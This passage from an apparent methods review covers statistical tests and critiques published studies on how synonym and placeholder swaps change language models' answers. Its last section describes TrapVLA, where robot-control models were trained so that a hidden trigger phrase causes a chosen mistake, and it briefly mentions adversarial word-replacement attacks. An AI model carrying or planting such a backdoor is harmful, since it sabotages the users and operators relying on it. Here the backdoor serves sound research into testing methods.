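Accuracy falls from 86 to 79 per cent. The test ignores the 170 questions with the same result in both arms and looks at the 30 with different results. If the high-salience swap made no difference to accuracy, those 30 should split like tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen about 1.6 per cent of the time. For larger numbers, one can calculate

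$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the two counts, here 22 and 8. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, and this one is 6.5.

The test detects a change in accuracy, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 15 answers went from right to wrong and 15 went from wrong to right, it would detect no change in accuracy. For the synonym test, a change in either direction is evidence that wording matters. The tester can therefore record whether each swap changed the original answer, and apply the same statistical test to "changed" and "unchanged" instead of "right" and "wrong". Ten swaps in one document should not count as ten separate questions, because their results are likely to be related.

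Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on original questions and on versions that a language model had rewritten with synonyms, then used McNemar's test to compare the answers. They set the temperature to zero and report no repeated runs or human check of the synonyms. In one example, Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" became a "ladder of necessities". A significant result shows that the rewriting affected accuracy, but bad synonyms like this one may have caused part of the effect.

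### When to compare distributions

If a swap lowers the probability of "no" from 0.95 to 0.85 in every document, McNemar's test on the most likely answers finds nothing. When the model's probabilities are available and the possible answers are few, the tester can calculate, for each question $i$,

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, H_i) - \mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, L_i),$$

where $P_i$, $H_i$ and $L_i$ are the distributions with the original text, the high-salience swap and the low-salience swap. A paired t-test then checks whether the average of $\Delta_i$ is further above zero than chance would explain. Yang and colleagues use this approach to compare edits with paraphrases. In their simulations, measures based on divergence detected moderate effects well, while the share of changed answers detected them hardly more often than the 5 per cent rate of false alarms.

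A divergence doesn't show the direction of a shift. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B chose between "professor" and "nurse" for each of 4,472 biographies. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a matched paraphrase did. The divergence showed a small but clear effect, but only a signed measure showed that making the person female moved the model away from "professor". The synonym test should likewise report how far the probability of the original answer fell. With thousands of questions, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant, so the size of the effect matters as well as its significance.

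For free text, Rauba and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Sample several answers from the original prompt and the same number from the altered one.
2. Use embeddings to measure how similar the original answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the altered prompt's answers.
3. Calculate the divergence between these two sets of similarities.
4. Pool all the answers, divide them at random into two groups, and repeat the calculation many times. The edit has a significant effect if the real division gives an unusually large divergence.

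The last step is necessary because two small samples from the same distribution usually differ a little, so the measured divergence is above zero even when the edit had no effect. The method can miss a change that the embeddings don't capture, perhaps even a reversal, so counting the answers would be safer for a yes-or-no question. Rauba and colleagues also found changes harder to detect in longer inputs, which is a disadvantage for testing retrieved documents.

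### What published studies have already done

Yang and colleagues come closest to using the whole design. For a medical case in which the gender edit changed one token, their matched paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly" in "somewhat intense ache", in effect a low-salience synonym. They also checked that their method could detect a strong effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller Llama model changed its answer 87 per cent of the time and the larger one 96 per cent. Adding a year to the patient's age instead had almost no effect on the smaller model's answers.

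Rauba and colleagues also paired edits that should change an answer with edits that should not. They asked models for advice on heart disease, then altered either an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's name, or a relevant one, such as the cholesterol level.

The table lists the nearest precedent for each part of the design. "None found" does not mean that none exists.

| Part of the design | Nearest precedent | What is missing |
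|---|---|---|
| Unchanged repeats | Yang and colleagues; Rauba and colleagues | Neither tested synonyms of salient words |
| Low-salience synonyms | The matched paraphrases of Yang and colleagues; Han and colleagues' masking of unimportant words | None found that chose synonyms for their low salience |
| Random positions | Yoo and colleagues; Jin and colleagues | Both attacked classifiers |
| High-salience synonyms | TextFooler and similar attacks | The search chose the synonyms by their effect on the output |
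| Meaning-changing edits | Yang and colleagues; Rauba and colleagues | Neither paired them with a synonym of the same word |
| No context | The ConSens score; Kim and colleagues' filter for answers from memory | Neither included synonym swaps |
| Judging before seeing outputs | Kim and colleagues' check that each altered document kept its evidence | None found for synonyms of salient words |
| New answers after choosing the words | None found | |
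| All six arms together | None found | |

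## What word-replacement tests have found in language models

Attacks on classifiers, such as TextFooler, choose influential words, but they target old models. Studies of newer language models mostly alter words throughout a text, or all the words of one kind, without measuring which words influence the answer. The study by Kostić and colleagues is the most useful of these for the synonym test, because models answer questions from a passage in one of its three benchmarks.

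### Synonyms in a supplied passage

That benchmark is SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles whose answers are phrases in the passage. Kostić and colleagues took 1,000 of the questions and had the language model Llama-3.3-70B replace words with synonyms. They told it to leave the answer phrase in the passage unchanged so the models under test could still copy it. For comparison, they also had Llama change the structure of the original sentences while keeping the words, such as by making active sentences passive.

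The main score, F1, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. Across the 23 models, F1 fell by an average of 3.38 points after the synonym rewriting and 2.72 points after the structural rewriting, which changed word order. This small difference is hard to interpret because the two kinds of rewriting probably altered different amounts of text.

Some of the lost points may not come from wrong answers. In the per-model results, the share of answers exactly matching the reference fell by an average of 4.2 points, while a score that gives credit for the same answer in different words fell by 1.8. If the reference answer is "1791" and a model replies "in 1791", the exact match fails even though the reply is right. The two scores use different scales, so comparing them can't establish how many correct replies were marked wrong.

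The fall in exact matches was statistically significant for 21 of the 23 models. One exception was the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters and did badly even before any words were replaced. The other was Qwen3-235B, one of the largest, which lost 2.1 points.

Protecting the answer phrase prevented the most harmful synonym errors. It also kept the edits away from the words that probably influenced the answer most, so the result is only weak evidence about salient words. Because Llama rewrote whole items, including the questions, the drop can't be attributed to changes in the passage alone. The models may also have known some of the answers from Wikipedia.

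A second benchmark, AMEGA, also provides some context by describing 20 patients. It asks 135 open questions about them, and a language model marks the answers against clinical guidelines. Scores fell by 1.25 points out of 50 after the synonym rewriting and by 0.54 after the structural rewriting. The drop after the synonym rewriting was significant for 9 of the 23 models.

### Questions that the rewriting may have broken

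The largest drop was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, where accuracy fell by 7.72 points after the synonym rewriting and 1.64 points after the structural rewriting. MMLU questions generally come without a document, so this result concerns the wording of the questions and answer options.

Here no answer phrase was protected. In the question about Maslow, the right answer became "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", which is also the name of a theory, became "Anticipation-benefit". Llama had been instructed to preserve technical terms but didn't do so in this case. Someone who had studied the subject might still find the right option by elimination, but recognising a theory by its name is easier than guessing which theory a strange phrase refers to.

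Kostić and colleagues describe the rewritten questions as equivalent in meaning, but no person checked them, so the 7.72-point change could come from harmless rewording, broken questions, or both. To find out, a rater who knows the subject would have to read a sample of the 15,858 questions, since other raters might well accept a phrase like "ladder of necessities".

Drug names would make a cleaner test because a tester could look up equivalents in a list instead of relying on a program to identify synonyms. For example, the tester could replace "Tylenol" in a patient's notes with "acetaminophen", its generic name, or the reverse. This would still require care because a brand can cover several products, some of which contain a second drug. If the model's answer changed, it might depend on the particular name, or it might fail to link the two names to the same drug. Asking the model whether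 the names refer to the same drug would help to show which explanation is right.

### Why larger models lost more on MMLU

On MMLU, larger models tended to lose more points after the synonym rewriting, with a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of the model's size. On SQuAD and AMEGA the correlation was negative (−0.47 and −0.67), so larger models tended to lose less.

One explanation is memorisation. MMLU has been public since 2020, and a larger model can remember more of its exact wording, but remembering it would no longer help once the questions are reworded. Kostić and colleagues similarly suggest that a top-scoring model may just be the best at fitting the benchmark's language.

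The other explanation is that weak models had little accuracy to lose. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 25 per cent. A model that starts at 39 per cent can't fall by much more than 14 points, however sensitive it is to wording. The last column of this table shows each model's loss divided by the number of points its original accuracy was above 25 per cent.

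| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost after synonyms | Share of accuracy above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

Measured this way, the loss hardly varies with size among the Gemma models, and the larger Qwen models lose less than the small one. The amount each model could lose therefore seems to explain most of the correlation. Memorisation may still play a part, since a larger model could lose more when synonyms replace memorised wording but offset this by handling unusual phrases better.

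Broken questions would produce much the same pattern. Suppose the rewriting made a share $b$ of the questions unanswerable, so that every model had to guess at them. A model with original accuracy $a$ would then lose about

$$b\,(a - 0.25).$$

If $b$ were 16 per cent, Qwen3 235B would lose 9.7 points and Gemma 3 4B would lose 5.2, close to the 9.4 and 5.7 they actually lost. The ranking of the models would also stay almost the same, and on MMLU the rank correlation between the original and rewritten scores was 0.98. The accuracy figures alone can't show whether 16 per cent of the questions were broken, because they would look similar if every model were equally sensitive to harmless rewording.

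### Replacing names with placeholders

If the names in a question don't affect the correct answer, a tester can replace them with placeholders instead of searching for good synonyms. Yu and Zhou (2026) did this in *Caliper*, using placeholders such as $X_1$ in questions about cause and effect. The questions in their main benchmark, CLadder, include all the necessary probabilities. In one, an alarm rings with a probability of 66 per cent for people who drink coffee and 42 per cent for people who don't, and the model has to decide whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. A model that works from the numbers should still answer yes when placeholders replace the names.

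The edits followed a rule that ignored salience. On questions about the effect of an intervention, such as the coffee question, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8 to 54.2 per cent. For nine larger models, with 70 billion to about a trillion parameters, it fell from 64.2 to 57.5 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the small models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing.

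Accuracy fell most on topics about which people have strong beliefs. Averaged over the small models, it fell by 21.3 points on stories about vaccines and 12.1 on stories about smoking, but rose by 8.8 on stories about water. This suggests that the models used what they had learned about the topic instead of the stated numbers. In one question, the numbers imply that having a sister doesn't raise the chance of low cholesterol, which is also the common-sense answer. Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly and with great confidence, but it switched to the wrong answer when different placeholders replaced "cholesterol" and "having".

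Yu and Zhou argue that a general increase in difficulty can't explain the drop, because accuracy on simpler questions about observed probabilities didn't fall. But the small models scored 50.8 per cent on those questions before the edit, which is close to guessing, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen. The same problem affects Yu and Zhou's control, which replaced names with invented words. The gap between original and edited questions disappeared there, but the models were already close to guessing, and Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every question about an intervention.

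Some of the edits also damaged the questions. In the coffee example, the program replaced "drinking" in the final question but left "drink coffee" in the statements of probability, so the question contained "$X_2$ coffee" with no definition of $X_2$. The three published examples are those with the largest drops in Qwen2.5-14B's confidence among the questions it got wrong after the edit, and in two of them the placeholder makes the sentence ungrammatical. Picking examples by the size of the effect may have favoured damaged questions, just as an attack ends up selecting bad synonyms. Yu and Zhou call such errors occasional but don't give a count.

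The larger models also had to answer with a single word, so they couldn't work through the numbers first. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, lost only 3.2 points. Part of the dependence on names may therefore come from having to answer without calculating, though this evidence is rough because about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's outputs contained no usable answer.

The drops were much larger on two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, CRASS and e-CARE. The larger models' accuracy fell from 91.6 to 62.0 per cent on CRASS and from 81.1 to 63.0 per cent on e-CARE. For these benchmarks the program replaced every noun, which removes information needed to answer the questions. If "the glass fell on the stone floor" becomes "the $X_1$ fell on the $X_2$ $X_3$", a careful reader can't tell whether $X_1$ broke. A model that used the text properly would lose accuracy too, so these drops are weaker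 evidence of reliance on wording than the smaller drops on CLadder.

### Remembered solutions to edited problems

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) removed so much of the text in programming prompts that models should have struggled to answer from what was left. They used 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each prompt contained a problem description and some starting code, including a function name that described the task. They edited each description up to ten times in a row and checked the models' programs with the original problem's tests.

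In one series of tests, the researchers deleted words from the description. With 90 per cent of it gone, about 85 per cent of the programs still passed. (One part of the paper says that each step deleted a tenth of the remaining tokens, which would have left about 35 per cent after ten steps.) When the researchers also replaced the function name with the uninformative "solved", the pass rate fell to 65 per cent.

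The models had probably seen many of these problems in training, and a descriptive name could prompt them to reproduce a known solution. But the name is also part of the context. A name like "countSegments" roughly describes the function's task, so a model might infer the problem from the name without having memorized it.

In another series, the edits were meant to change the task, such as by replacing "max" with "min". On average, 46 per cent of the programs still passed the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54 per cent as having adapted to the new wording. The study covers six models, but the figures with the function name visible come from only GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To save money, Ismailov and Asanova ran the reasoning versions only with the name hidden.

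Failing the old tests doesn't show that a program solves the new problem. Between 8 and 15 per cent of the problems went unsolved before the edits, so the edits can account for at most about 39 to 46 of the 54 percentage points. Some of those failures may have been unsuccessful attempts at the new problem. A program could also solve the new problem and still pass the old tests, if the edit didn't change any of the outputs they check. The researchers acknowledge both limitations. Writing new tests for each altered problem would address them.

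The 54 per cent is also an average over up to ten successive edits. By the tenth, fewer than 30 per cent of programs passed for most models. The share that passed after a single reversal must have been above the average, so models probably ignored single reversals more than 46 per cent of the time.

A third series replaced ordinary words with technical ones. One problem asks for the number of segments, or unbroken runs of "non-space characters", in a string. The edits changed "characters" to "scalars", "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and "morphemes" in turn. A phoneme is a unit of sound, not a synonym for a character, but the instructions had asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a one-word change that would make solutions fail the old tests, not for a synonym.

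With these edits, 56 per cent of programs passed the original tests, or 46 per cent when the function name was hidden. On the segments problem, all six models kept the original solution. Ismailov and Asanova treat this as a failure to adapt, but it seems a reasonable response to meaningless wording. A string of text contains no phonemes, and the number of runs of characters between spaces doesn't depend on what the characters are called.

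The models' explanations changed more readily than their programs. More than half of the explanations that differed noticeably from the originals came with a program that still passed the old tests. In one case, a model repeated the new word "morphemes" in brackets and then solved the old problem. A tester who compares whole replies might therefore conclude that the program depends on the word when it doesn't.

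The study has no edits with real synonyms, such as "maximum" for "max", to pair with the reversals.

### Effects beyond those of other edits

In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced words with synonyms from a standard programming library. They divided prompts into parts, altered one part at a time, and tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The four tasks were judging answers to medical questions, translating Latin, calculating password strength and writing code. The table shows the average attack success rate for the synonym edits.

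| Part of the prompt | All synonym edits | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Main instruction | 59.7% | 65.0% |
| Additional information | 55.2% | 60.6% |
| Output format | 53.6% | 60.5% |
| Examples | 53.2% | 59.8% |
| Role given to the model | 51.8% | 58.3% |
| Control | 54.7% | 61.2% |

These figures need to be compared with the control, in which the "attack" succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time even though, according to the paper, it altered no meaningful part of the prompt. The measure counts any wrong or poor output as a success, apparently even if the model would have produced it anyway. Synonyms in the main instruction raised the rate by 5.0 percentage points over the control, and synonyms in the additional information raised it by 0.5. For the other three parts of the prompt, the rate was lower than for the control, although Zheng and colleagues state that the control had the lowest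 rates.

The main instruction was the only part where synonyms made a clear difference. In the published examples, this part includes the question or the text to translate, so changing it also changes the task. The additional information is closer to the kind of context the synonym test is meant for, but in these prompts it was mostly advice and background, such as a reminder to check that an answer is complete.

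The filter makes the second column harder to use. It ranked the altered prompts by how much their perplexity had risen and kept the top fifth, the ones that had become most surprising to a language model. According to the paper, this keeps the edits plausible, but a synonym with the wrong sense also makes a sentence surprising. The rates rose by 5 to 7 points in every row, including the control. People reviewed how the prompts were divided into parts, but the paper doesn't describe a similar review of the synonyms.

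Random words provide a different kind of baseline for synonyms. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 300 Wikipedia texts in six ways, including typing errors, WordNet synonyms and random words, and gave them to six small models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They chose the positions to alter at random and don't report checking whether the synonyms preserved the meaning. The table shows how much the edits raised GPT-2's average surprise per token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token) from 3.92 on the original texts.

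| Chance of replacing each word | Rise with synonyms | Rise with random words |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 1.51 | 3.46 |
| 50% | 2.15 | 4.64 |

A rise of 0.30 means the model gave a typical token about a quarter less probability than before. Synonyms had less than half the effect of random words at every rate, so the models benefited from the similarity in meaning, or at least from words that suited the sentence better. But the program may also have made fewer replacements when it used synonyms, because WordNet has no entries for words such as "the" and "of", and this could explain part of the difference.

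The measure also appears to include the model's surprise at the replacement words themselves, which would be high for a rare synonym even if the model handled the rest of the text normally. It doesn't assess the model's answers, but Chan and colleagues also had the models continue each text and compared the continuations before and after the edits. With a 5 per cent chance of replacement, the continuations differed by 0.13 after synonyms and 0.21 after random words, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Two continuations that differ this much can still have the same meaning.

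Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of choosing the position from the effect of choosing the replacement. They picked positions at random and replaced the token at each one with either a random token or the one that gradients identified as most disruptive. At a replacement rate of 5 per cent, GPT-2's surprise rose to 4.81 with random tokens and 5.38 with the chosen ones. The chosen tokens were more disruptive in all six models, so the choice of replacement matters even when positions are random. But the search could pick any token in the vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the worst synonym would do.

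### A phrase with a known effect

The researchers in all these studies had to infer what the models depended on, whereas Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, trained the dependence into models that control robots. They added an ordinary-looking phrase to the start of some instructions and trained the models to make a particular mistake whenever it appeared, such as closing the gripper too early. In one set of simulated tasks, a model completed 96.8 per cent when the phrase was absent and made the intended mistake in 98.6 to 99.4 per cent of trials when it was present. Each of four phrases produced a different mistake, so the model was responding to the particular phrase and not just to the presence of extra words.

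A model like this could help check the synonym test itself. A good salience method should rank the planted phrase near the top, and deleting the phrase should stop the mistake. Replacing one of its words with a synonym would then show whether the mistake depends on the exact wording. If the mistake still occurred, the model might be responding to the phrase's meaning, but the unchanged words might also be enough to trigger it. To distinguish these explanations, the tester would have to replace all the distinctive words in the phrase, first one at a time and then together.
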